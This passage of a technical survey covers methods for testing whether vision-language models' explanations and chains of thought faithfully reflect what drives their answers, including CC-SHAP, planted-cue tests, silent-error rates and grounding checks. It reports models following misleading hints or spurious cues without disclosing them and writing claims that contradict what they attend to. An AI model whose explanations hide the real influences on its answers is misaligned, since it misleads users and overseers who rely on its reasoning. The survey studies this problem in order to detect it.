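The contributions are *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of an output when the model receives only the parts in the set $S$, with the rest masked. The Shapley value of part $j$ is the average change in probability from adding it, over all orders in which the $N$ parts could be added. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

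$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{N} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Together, the values add up to the difference between the probability with all parts and with none. Suppose the cardinal photograph has two parts, the bird and the snow, and the prompt is always visible. With invented numbers, the probability of "cardinal" is 0.10 with neither part, 0.20 with the bird alone, 0.60 with the snow alone and 0.90 with both:

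$$\phi_{\text{bird}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.20-0.10)+(0.90-0.60)\bigr] = 0.20$$

$$\phi_{\text{snow}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.60-0.10)+(0.90-0.20)\bigr] = 0.60$$

The total is 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10. CC-SHAP then divides each value by the sum of the absolute values, so the answer's profile is (0.25, 0.75).

An explanation has several words, so CC-SHAP computes a profile for each and averages them. Suppose the explanation is "red, crested", treated as two tokens. The contributions of bird and snow are 0.40 and 0.10 for "red", and 0.45 and −0.05 for "crested". The profiles are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, −0.1), with an average of (0.85, 0.05). The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's profile and this average:

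$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.85 + 0.75 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.25^2+0.75^2}\,\sqrt{0.85^2+0.05^2}} = 0.37$$

An explanation that also relied on the snow, with a profile of (0.40, 0.60), would score 0.96. The scale runs from −1 for opposite profiles to 1 for matching ones.

$N$ parts can form $2^N$ possible sets, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample only $2N+1$ of them. They usually divide the image into 36 patches, to match the length of the text. One example still takes about 7 minutes on a data-center GPU, or 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

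### What CC-SHAP found in VLMs

Parcalabescu and Frank tested four 7-billion-parameter VLMs released in 2023 and 2024. They also computed the text's share of all contributions, ignoring whether each was positive or negative; the image accounts for the rest. The table shows averages on VALSE, the caption task.

| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation after the answer | Text share, chain before the answer | CC-SHAP, explanation after | CC-SHAP, chain before |
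|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 88% | 71% | 64% | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 96% | 85% | 75% | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 91% | 87% | 84% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 87% | 85% | 84% | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Text contributed much more than the image to every model's answers. The image contributed more to explanations than to answers, especially when the explanation came before the answer. This difference was smallest for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest model and the only one with positive scores on this task.

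A model with a text share of 90% may still have used the picture, because the text includes the question and both captions, which any model needs to answer. In classification, hiding the list of species would have a similar effect. Keeping the prompt visible and dividing only the image into parts, as in the example above, would give a more useful profile.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of the VLMs are less self-consistent than text-only models, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. In their earlier study of 11 text-only models, explanations written after the answer scored between −0.19 and 0.25 on three tasks, and most of the higher scores came from models trained for chat. The three negative averages in the table fall within that range. On open questions about pictures, three of the four VLMs had positive scores, and mPLUG-Owl3 reached 0.43.

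### Unnatural chains, common causes and doubtful attributions

A model does not normally write "blue feathers" while looking at a red bird, so its response to that text may not show how it uses its own chains. One way to reduce this problem is to sample many chains for the same photograph and compare the labels that follow different concepts. Another is to reuse a chain that the model wrote for a blue jay. Zhang's image swaps also use the models' own words, though the words no longer fit the picture. A weakness of comparing sampled chains is that whatever led the model to write "crest" in one of them may also have led it to the label.

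That weakness comes from a common cause. If the image influences the chain and the label separately, as in the second causal picture introduced earlier, the two will usually agree even though the chain has no effect on the label. Both CC-SHAP and Zhao and colleagues' consistency rate can be high in this case. A concept swap can detect the problem because the experimenter changes the chain independently of the image. A common cause is not a problem for an explanation written after the label, which can be faithful only if the same factors shaped the explanation and the label.

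The contributions that CC-SHAP calculates may misrepresent the model. Masking most of a photograph creates inputs unlike anything in training, and testing only a sample of the possible sets of masked inputs gives only an estimate of each contribution. A patch can also contain both a crest and red feathers, so its contribution can't be assigned to either concept alone. Researchers could test the attributions by comparing the effect of covering the patches with the highest values to the effect of covering random patches of the same size.

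Even accurate contributions show only which parts of the input the model used, not how it interpreted them. If a model uses snow in the image to label a bird, then writes that the bird is standing on white sand, both outputs depend on the same patches. CC-SHAP would therefore be high even though the explanation names the wrong feature, so the score needs to be paired with a separate check of the explanation's content.

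Zhang's experiments show that even when a label clearly depends on the chain, a false sentence in the chain can explain the wrong answer without explaining why the model wrote that sentence. When models wrote a false relation, such as saying the wrong shape was in front, a simple classifier trained on their internal activations could still identify the true order at that word.

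## Testing explanations with planted and natural misleading cues

A false sentence in a chain may be caused by something outside it, such as a hint in the prompt or a mark on the image. Experimenters can plant such a cue so that they know what changed the label and can check whether the explanation mentions it. Unlike removing a bird's crest, which tests a feature that should affect the label, planting a cue tests one that should not.

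### Building matched inputs

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a procedure with three steps:

1. Make two versions of each question that differ only in the cue. In one version the cue points to the right answer, and in the other it points to a wrong one.
2. Compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. If the gap could easily be due to chance, stop, because there may be no influence to report.
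3. Take the questions where the answer followed the cue, and check whether the chain gives the cue as a reason.

For the cardinal photograph, one prompt could include "I think this is a northern cardinal" and the other "I think this is a scarlet tanager".

The second step uses *McNemar's test*, which looks only at the questions where the two versions led to different results. Let $a$ be the number that the model got right only with the helpful cue, and $b$ the number it got right only with the misleading cue:

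$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

Suppose a model classifies 100 bird photographs, each once with a helpful cue and once with a misleading one. It gets 60 right both times, 15 wrong both times, 20 right only with the helpful cue and 5 right only with the misleading one. Its accuracy is 80% with helpful cues and 65% with misleading ones, and the test statistic is $15^2/25 = 9.0$. If the type of cue had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 9.0 or more about 0.3% of the time. A model whose answers changed more often could have the same 15-point gap, with 45 photographs right only with the helpful cue and 30 right only with the misleading one. The statistic would then be $15^2/75 = 3.0$, which is not significant at the 5% level.

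The 5 changes in the wrong direction also matter for the third step because the cue can't explain them, so they suggest how often the answer changes for other reasons. If about 5 of the 20 changes toward the cue are also noise, a model that always reported the cue's influence would mention it in only about 15 of those 20 chains. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't correct for this noise, but *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* does so by sampling ten replies with the hint and ten without it to see how often the model picks the hinted answer anyway.

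When the two sets contain different images, the results can't be paired, so an ordinary test for two proportions applies. This test needs more images. With 80 of 100 photographs right in one set and 65 of 100 in the other, its squared statistic is 5.6 instead of 9.0.

### Hints, marks and positions

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 12 VLMs on 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. Colored boxes marked the objects. Each type of cue had a text version and a visual version:

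| Type of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | A sentence suggesting an answer | The hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

GPT-4.1 sorted the chains into three classes. A chain *relied on* the cue if it gave the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer. It *discarded* the cue if it mentioned the cue but treated it as irrelevant. Otherwise, the cue was *unmentioned*. Only chains that relied on the cue counted as faithful. A discarded cue can mislead a reader more than an unmentioned one, because the chain presents the cue as irrelevant even though the experiment showed that it influenced the answer.

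The cue appeared as a reason much more often in the chains of the models trained by reinforcement learning (QVQ-72B, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5), which also had smaller accuracy gaps. The rate for the other models was close to zero, however strongly the cue affected them. But OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's chain, and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to write its chain in the answer. The results for o4-mini and Gemini therefore describe the text that a user can obtain, which may differ from the hidden reasoning.

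Even the reinforcement-trained models mentioned visual cues less often than text cues, and markings less often than hints. They almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the side an object was on. Showing them 25 examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer did not make them mention it more often. They were less likely to give the cue as a reason when it pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to a wrong one. A model that uses the snow to label a cardinal correctly might therefore leave the snow out of its explanation, but mention it after a mistake.

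Some chains supported the right answer but ended with a different one. One described a refrigerator as looking smaller and farther away than a door, but its final answer was that the refrigerator was closer. Such switches were more common when the cue was misleading, so they can alert a reader to a misleading cue even if the chain never mentions it. But they were less common with visual cues, which the chains also mentioned least.

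### Backgrounds and hair color

Balasubramanian and colleagues also ran two image classification tests with cues that models may have learned to rely on in training, instead of hints added to the question. In Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset, the model classifies each bird as a water bird or a land bird, and the background shows water or land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it classifies each person as blond or not. Blond hair is more common among the women in the dataset, so gender is a possible cue.

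The table shows accuracy when the cue fits the true label and when it doesn't, and how often the cue appeared as a reason in the chain. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Waterbirds, cue fits | Waterbirds, cue misleads | Background given as reason | CelebA, cue fits | CelebA, cue misleads | Gender given as reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72 | 54 | 81 | 91 | 89 | 0 |
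| InternVL2.5-78B | 98 | 85 | 72 | 92 | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93 | 34 | 67 | 91 | 88 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 | 64 | 76 | 91 | 88 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98 | 75 | 88 | 92 | 82 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97 | 49 | 41 | 94 | 88 | 0 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95 | 36 | 94 | 94 | 87 | 0 |
| VLM-R1 | 93 | 29 | 83 | 85 | 89 | 0 |
| QVQ-72B | 96 | 62 | 88 | 93 | 85 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 96 | 85 | 87 | 93 | 86 | 0 |
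| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 86 | 81 | 81 | 76 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 90 | 70 | 92 | 87 | 0 |

On Waterbirds, every model openly used the background, at rates from 41% to 94%. The advantage of reinforcement learning mostly disappeared, with the four models trained that way averaging 82%, against 71% for the six ordinary models and 89% for LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, which the paper classes as trained on written chains. A model whose explanations disclose hints well may therefore be no better than others at disclosing the influence of a background.

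On CelebA, the rate was 0 for 11 models and 1% for QVQ-72B. Many chains mentioned the person's gender, but not as a reason for the hair color, a distinction that a keyword search would have missed. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models disclose a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, as when they use a bird's surroundings to tell what kind of bird it is, but not when they use gender to judge hair color. If they are right, explanations tend to leave out the influences that a reader would object to.

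The CelebA result is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The accuracy gaps were at most 10 points, compared with 7 to 64 points on Waterbirds, and the gap for VLM-R1 went the other way. The photographs also show different people, so the groups may differ in more than gender. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2-VL recognized blond hair about equally well in men (96.6%) and women (98.3%), but was right for 81.7% of the men labeled non-blond and 74.8% of the women. Many of the labels were doubtful because even people found the hair color ambiguous. If more of the non-blond women had light brown hair, a model could make more mistakes on them without using gender at all, and it would be accurate for its chain to leave gender out.

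The Waterbirds dataset has a different weakness, since a model might take "water bird" to mean any bird on water. Hosseini and colleagues ruled this out by listing the kinds of bird that count as water birds. The background still affected Qwen2-VL, which correctly classified 96.0% of land birds pictured on land but only 64.0% of those pictured on water. Hosseini and colleagues did not examine explanations, and they consider the dataset too artificial to represent ordinary use.

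Matched pairs would improve both tests. Researchers could put the same bird on both backgrounds, or change a person's apparent gender without changing their hair, and then apply McNemar's test.

### Text and visual cues on chest X-rays

*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs on questions about chest X-rays after changing the text or the image. It scored their explanations on clinical fidelity, causal attribution and whether they expressed suitable confidence. Text cues shifted the explanations more than visual cues did, and explanations that acknowledged a planted cue were not necessarily grounded.

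Four radiologists took part in a study to check the scoring. Their agreement with the scores, measured by a rank correlation (1 is perfect, 0 is none), was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. All three values were within the range of agreement among the radiologists. For confidence, this means that at least some radiologists hardly agreed with each other, so the score is not very informative. On attribution, the most reliable of the three, both groups of models did poorly, with commercial models scoring 25.0% and open ones 1.4%.

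Text and visual cues usually differ in more than location, since a sentence that names an answer is much more explicit than a thick box. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* used math problems with diagrams and moved the hint from the prompt into the image without changing its wording. Most hints had about the same influence in both places and were about as easy to detect from the chain of thought. The main exception was a subtle hint written as a line of debugging output, which measurably affected most models only when it was in the image.

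### Fewer silent errors, more errors

A developer might take more acknowledgment as a sign that a model copes better with misleading cues. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this with two measures. For scene $i$, let $F_i$ be 1 if the model chose the wrong answer that the cue suggested, and $A_i$ be 1 if the explanation acknowledged any cue. Over $n$ scenes,

$$\text{targeted-error rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i, \qquad \text{silent-error rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,(1 - A_i)$$

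A *silent error* is thus a wrong answer that follows a cue without the explanation mentioning any cue. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the colors of polygons in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without cues. It saw each scene once with a misleading mark in the image and once with the mark and a misleading text:

| Outcome | Mark only | Mark and text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a cue, acknowledged one | 4 | 43 |
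| Followed a cue, acknowledged none | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, acknowledged a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, acknowledged none | 3 | 1 |
| Targeted-error rate | (4 + 40) / 50 = 88% | (43 + 6) / 50 = 98% |
| Silent-error rate | 40 / 50 = 80% | 6 / 50 = 12% |

Adding the text reduced silent errors from 40 to 6, but the model followed the cues in 49 scenes, up from 44. Someone who tracked only silent errors would have concluded that the model had improved greatly, even though it was now almost always wrong.

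The explanations also did not become more transparent about the image mark. Of the explanations for the 49 errors with both cues, 35 mentioned only the text, 3 only the mark, 5 both and 6 neither. The mark therefore went unmentioned in 41, compared with 40 before. The whole decrease came from explanations that mentioned the new text.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues chose this comparison after the fact. The rise in targeted errors is a net change of only five scenes, and it is no longer significant after correcting for all 24 comparisons. The drop in silent errors is much larger, but only three of the four models showed the pattern on polygons. On photographs with recolored objects, both rates rose for all four models. Qwen2.5-VL went from following the cue in 19 of 68 scenes to following it in 57, and its silent errors rose from 19 to at least 49. The experiment is best read as a counterexample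 to the idea that a model with fewer silent errors is better at resisting misleading cues.

Asking models to disclose misleading cues did not reliably stop them from following those cues. When a prompt told Qwen2.5-VL to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from 6 to 0, but the model still followed the cues in 39 of the 40 scenes. On 65 recolored photographs, targeted errors rose from 83.1% to 95.4%. Targeted errors rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

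Newer commercial models varied just as much. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 questions that involved comparing pictures, without ever acknowledging them, but did not follow them in any of 48 recolored photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged a cue each of those 20 times.

### What an unmentioned cue proves

Researchers disagree about whether a chain is unfaithful just because it omits a cue that changed the answer. Many studies with planted cues assume that it is. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this rule in its evaluation of 12 open text-only models, mentioned earlier. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers, so the result depended on which text was checked. Young also reports that classifying the same 10,276 cases with different methods changed the overall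 rate by up to 12.9 points.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give a formal version of this strict view. Among other conditions, they require a chain to be complete:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain and $A$ the answer. The formula means that, given the chain, the prompt should provide almost no further information about the answer. A hint that changes the answer but not the chain violates this condition.

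Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this rule wrongly counts incomplete chains as unfaithful. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they point out that every explanation simplifies. They tested text-only models with three kinds of hints, including a Stanford professor's opinion and an answer in the metadata. At least 80% of the smaller models' chains failed the usual test. They offered three arguments that many of these chains were still faithful in some sense.

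First, other tests gave different results. Replacing the failed chains with dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint. In a different combination of models and tasks, removing single steps from the model's parameters changed the answer in at least half of the testable cases. These chains, or the knowledge in them, evidently affected the answers.

The second argument uses repeated sampling. If $c$ of $n$ chains that followed the hint also mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen chains does so is

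$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 out of 10 chains mention the hint, the chance that at least one sampled chain mentions it is 20% for one chain and 78% for five. For the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% with 16 chains. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a single chain is often too short to include everything that influenced the answer. But a model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its chains would also reach 89% with 16. The result shows that the model can report the hint, which is little help to someone who reads one chain. For the other two hints, sampling more chains barely helped the smaller models.

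The third argument is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. With $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ and $x_h$ for the prompt without and with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ for the chains written in each case, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

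Suppose the probability of "scarlet tanager" is 5% with neither the hint nor the chain it led to, 35% with only the hint and 45% with only that chain. The direct effect is 30 points and the indirect effect is 40. In the actual experiments, chains that never mentioned the professor's hint had a clear indirect effect for all three small models on all three tasks, so they influenced the answer and were not just added after the model had settled on one.

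Such a chain still hides that the hint led the model to write, say, "black wings". It might even satisfy the completeness formula, because the chain already carries the hint's influence. The table compares four possible chains that end in "scarlet tanager" because of a misleading hint:

| What the chain says | Faithful for Balasubramanian and colleagues | Acknowledged for Rahimiakbar and colleagues | Its stated reasons support the label |
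|---|---|---|---|
| The hint suggests a tanager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hint is irrelevant, but the wings are black | No | Yes | Yes |
| The wings are black | No | No | Yes |
| The wings are red and there is a crest | No | No | No |

The dispute is mostly about the third row. An unmentioned cue shows that the chain left out a factor that drove the prediction, and a developer looking for that factor needs to know this, whatever the omission is called. Zaman and Srivastava are still right to ask for other tests, because the omission doesn't prove that the chain had no effect on the label.

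Both sides also depend on their judge models. Zaman and Srivastava's judge was poor. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. Their first argument still held up when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words. The judge in the polygon and photograph experiments matched the final human labels in 112 of 113 cases.

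### Cues nobody thought to plant

A planted-cue test covers only the cues that its designers thought of. For example, a bird classifier could ignore every written hint and mark they planted and still recognize cardinals by the snow in the background.

An influence is also harder to spot when the judge doesn't know what to look for. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* found that a judge model was good at detecting a hint's influence in the chains of reasoning-trained models when told that there might be a hint. It did worse when asked only whether the model had relied on the text or the image, because the long, fluent chains read like genuine visual reasoning. The pattern was reversed for ordinary models. These mentioned the hint less, but their shorter chains contradicted the picture more visibly.

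Automated searches can suggest cues to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose factors that might affect text-based decisions, such as loan approvals, and then add each factor to the input or remove it. They counted a factor as a hidden influence if it significantly affected decisions under McNemar's test and was cited in at most 30% of the decisions that changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. The search also found influences that earlier manual studies of these tasks had not covered, such as Spanish fluency and writing formality.

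Testing many cues requires a stricter threshold, because some will look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% threshold by the number of factors they test. With 20 factors, the threshold becomes 0.25%, which the result of 9.0 in the bird example would narrowly miss.

SpurLens uses GPT-4 to list objects that often appear with a class and an object detector to find photographs with and without those objects. For one LLaVA model, the strongest cue SpurLens found for birds was a feeder, which led the model to report birds that weren't there. Across the classes of COCO, a large photo collection, GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0% of objects when their strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Warning three of the tested models about the strongest cue did not reliably close the gap.

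SpurLens compares different photographs and picks the cue with the largest gap, so its results need confirmation. A researcher could remove the feeder from each photograph, check with McNemar's test that the label changes, and only then look for the feeder in the explanations. SpurLens also drops anything that an object detector can't outline, such as sunlight, so it would miss a model's reliance on flat winter light to recognize cardinals.

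## Checking and correcting single steps against the image

Checking whether each sentence of a chain is true of the image is easier than finding out what drove the label, which requires edits or planted cues. The check also identifies which sentences a developer needs to correct. Several papers call a chain that passes such a check "faithful", but under the definitions used here it is grounded and may not be faithful.

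### Two meanings of "faithful"

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, distinguish *perceptual faithfulness*, which means that the steps match the image, from *behavioral faithfulness*, which means that they match the process behind the answer. They worked on perceptual faithfulness because a program can check a step against the image but has no access to the model's decision process. They expect grounded steps to lead to behavioral faithfulness, but they did not measure this, and they acknowledge that a chain can have either property without the other.

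In the cardinal example, the model correctly mentioned the crest, but that mention may have played no part in the label. The "black wings" in the mistaken tanager answer were not in the image, yet they were the model's actual reason for that answer.

Correcting a chain can therefore make it less faithful. Suppose a checker flags "black wings", the model changes it to "red wings", and the label stays "scarlet tanager". Every step is now true, but the chain no longer includes the step that explained the wrong label.

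Grounding still matters because users may rely on a chain's statements about the image, and because a false statement can cause a wrong answer. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested ten open reasoning VLMs on 3,000 questions about natural scenes, charts and mathematics. When a false visual statement was inserted into a model's thinking on questions it could otherwise solve, the model often adopted the statement. Models recovered far less often when the correct information was in an image than when it was in equivalent text. An outside check can catch errors that the model would leave uncorrected.

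### Finding and rewriting false sentences

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, built a check that needs no training and no reference explanations. A judge model first describes the image, then sorts the sentences of a chain into two types. Perception sentences describe the image, such as "the bird has a crest". Reasoning sentences draw conclusions, such as "a crest rules out a tanager". The judge then marks each perception sentence as true or false of the image. The unfaithful perception rate (UPR) is

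$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{false perception sentences}}{\text{all perception sentences}}$$

The calculation pools the sentences from a whole dataset. If one chain has 1 false perception sentence out of 2 and another has none out of 8, the UPR is 10% (1 out of 10), not 25%, the average of the two chains' rates.

To validate the judge, two of the researchers annotated 300 chains by hand. The chains averaged 5.7 sentences, of which each annotator marked about 0.6 as false. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with the annotators on the number of perception sentences (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on the number of false ones (0.69). Agreement on false sentences ranged from 0.82 on college-level questions to 0.56 on school science questions, which is below the 0.6 that Uppaal and colleagues consider acceptable. These figures compare only the counts per chain,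 so if a person and the judge each found one false sentence, they counted as agreeing even if they had picked different ones.

The correction method uses a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to look for the first perception sentence that is false and matters for the question. The VLM rewrites only that sentence, with up to three attempts, and then continues the chain from there. The table shows results in percent for four 7B models trained to reason.

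| Model | Test set | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 | 1.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

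The UPR fell by more than half in every row. But the detector and the judge come from the same model family, and their verdicts were nearly identical. The detector's F1 score for false sentences was 97.8 when measured against the judge's labels. The method therefore removes the sentences that the judge would mark as false, including any true ones it would mark by mistake. People did not score the corrected chains, so the improvement may be smaller by human standards.

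Rewriting also failed often. Of 5,532 flagged sentences, the model fixed 2,096 on the first attempt, 794 on the second and 425 on the third, and failed to fix the other 2,217 (40%). Uppaal and colleagues write that most false sentences need only one attempt, but by their counts the first attempt fixed 38% of the flagged sentences.

The changes in accuracy are some evidence that the answers depended on the chains, since the method intervenes only on the text. However, the detector may also have revealed answers. In the rewriting prompt's example, the question is whether a woman is wearing a hat, and the corrected sentence is "She is wearing a hat." When a question has two options, knowing that a sentence is wrong can be enough to pick the right option. A useful control would flag true sentences at random and count how many answers change.

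Better grounding did not reliably improve accuracy. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's UPR on MMVP fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude, but its accuracy also fell, from 35.0% to 32.0%. Some corrections may come too late to change VLMs' answers, which are often fixed early in the reasoning. However, *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* found that models trained to reason corrected themselves more than other models did.

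All of these test sets consist of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Perception and reasoning are harder to separate in image classification, because "this is a northern cardinal" both describes the image and states the answer. A checker should skip sentences that name a class, because correcting them would reveal the label. The judge could also make the same mistake as the model it checks. If it recognizes a cardinal, it may accept "it has a crest" even when a leaf hides the crest. Concept precision avoids this problem where expert labels exist. Using it seems worthwhile, because the judge of Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues agreed only weakly with people about which claims were true.

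### Missing a difference or reasoning past it

A false sentence doesn't show whether the model missed something in the image or detected it and then wrote something else. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SPD-Faith Bench* with a spot-the-difference task. They edited everyday photographs by recoloring, removing or moving objects, and people checked the results. Of the 3,000 image pairs, 2,000 have one difference and 1,000 have two to five.

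One test asks a model whether two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different, and counts a "yes" to both as a contradiction. From the easiest to the hardest pairs, the contradiction rate rose from 5.0% to 22.8% for GPT-4o and from 16.5% to 37.5% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell from 23.0% to 12.2%, but only because the model called 90.1% of the hardest pairs the same, compared with 76.0% of the easiest. A low contradiction rate can therefore mean that a model consistently fails to detect differences.

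For pairs with several differences, the main measure is difference reasoning faithfulness (DRF). It is the share of the model's $n$ claims $c_i$ that match one of the true differences $g_j$:

$$\text{DRF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, \phi(c_i, g_j)$$

Here $\phi$ is 1 if a judge model finds that the claim matches the difference, and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, the DRF measures grounding, because it compares the claims with the images rather than with whatever led to the model's answer.

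GLM-4.5V, the best of 12 models, had a DRF of 58.3%, although it scored 92.5% for noticing differences. Lv and colleagues call this gap "seeing but lying". But they define the noticing score in two ways, as detecting that any difference exists and as giving roughly the right number, and a model can do either without locating a single change. The prompt also encourages the model to invent differences, because it presents the number the model reported as fact and asks the model to find them all.

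Lv and colleagues identify two types of failure by comparing two maps of the image. One shows which areas the model attends to, and the other shows which areas favor the word it writes.

- **Perceptual blindness:** neither map picks out the changed area. In one case, the model called two pictures the same although the furniture had swapped places.
- **Perception-reasoning dissociation:** the attention map picks out the changed area, but the text contradicts it. In one case, attention fell on food that differed between the pictures, and the model described the food as identical.

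*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites earlier work that also found models attending to the right evidence without using it. But attention to an area is weak proof that a model saw the change there. A model could attend to a bird's head and still fail to tell whether the bird has a crest. *When to Call an Apple Red* also objects that when every question has a correct answer, a benchmark can't separate unfaithful reasoning from difficulty. The contradiction rates have this problem, because they rose for GPT-4o and Claude as the differences became harder to see.

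To reduce both failures, Lv and colleagues propose SAGE, a method that changes the model's computation while it writes and needs no training. It has three stages:

1. It increases attention to the image and reduces attention to the system prompt, with a further increase when attention to the image fades during the chain.
2. It slightly weakens the feed-forward layers, which store much of the model's learned knowledge, when their output diverges strongly from that of the attention layers.
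3. It runs the model a second time with the most relevant image areas masked, and favors words that score higher when those areas are visible.

With $L$ for a word's score on the full image and $L_{\text{mask}}$ for its score on the masked one, the third stage computes

$$L_{\text{final}} = L + 0.5 \times \max(0,\; L - L_{\text{mask}})$$

Suppose the model is describing the cardinal's head. "Crested" scores 4.0 on the full image and 2.0 with the head masked, while "smooth" scores 4.5 and 5.0. Adding half of the 2.0 drop to the full-image score for "crested" gives 4.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 5.0. "Smooth" stays at 4.5 because masking doesn't lower its score, so the model writes "crested".

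This stage increases the image's causal effect on the words, but it doesn't make the label depend on the words. It can also strengthen a misreading. If the model misclassifies shaded wings as black, masking the wings lowers the score of "black", so SAGE will favor that word.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SAGE raised the DRF from 29.5% to 33.7%, with 2.8 of the 4.2 points coming from the third stage. About two-thirds of the claims still matched no real difference. A second measure, of whether the model described the same differences under both questions, rose from 38.2% to 43.8%. (The paper abbreviates both this measure and the contradiction rate as CR, although higher is better for one and lower for the other.)

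The gain also depends on the factor 0.5 in the formula. With 0.25 the DRF was 31.2%, with 0.75 it was 30.7%, and with 1.0 it was 25.6%, which is lower than without SAGE. These comparisons used the same benchmark as the main result, so the gain on new images could be smaller. The experiments show a modest improvement in grounding, but they did not test whether the answers depend on the chains and did not include image classification.

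### Checking the objects that a chain mentions

The Faithful-First method of Li and colleagues scores each step by whether the objects it mentions exist in the image. A language model lists the objects. For each one, a small network on top of CLIP estimates the probability $c_p$ that the image contains it, and an object detector searches for it and returns a confidence $c_g$. The combined confidence $c$ and the object's score $f$ are

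$$c = 0.7\,c_p + 0.3\,c_g, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c < 0.4 \\ c & \text{if } 0.4 \le c \le 0.6 \\ 1 & \text{if } c > 0.6 \end{cases}$$

A step's score is the average of its objects' scores, and a chain's score is the average of its steps' scores. Suppose a step mentions a bird, snow, a twig and a feeder, with combined confidences of 0.93, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.23. These confidences give object scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the step's score is 0.625.

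The correcting part, FaithAct, gives the results of these checks back to the model, including the location and number of the objects found. The model then rewrites its chain using only objects that passed. The algorithm checks all the objects after the model has written a complete chain, although Li and colleagues describe it as verifying each step before the model moves on.

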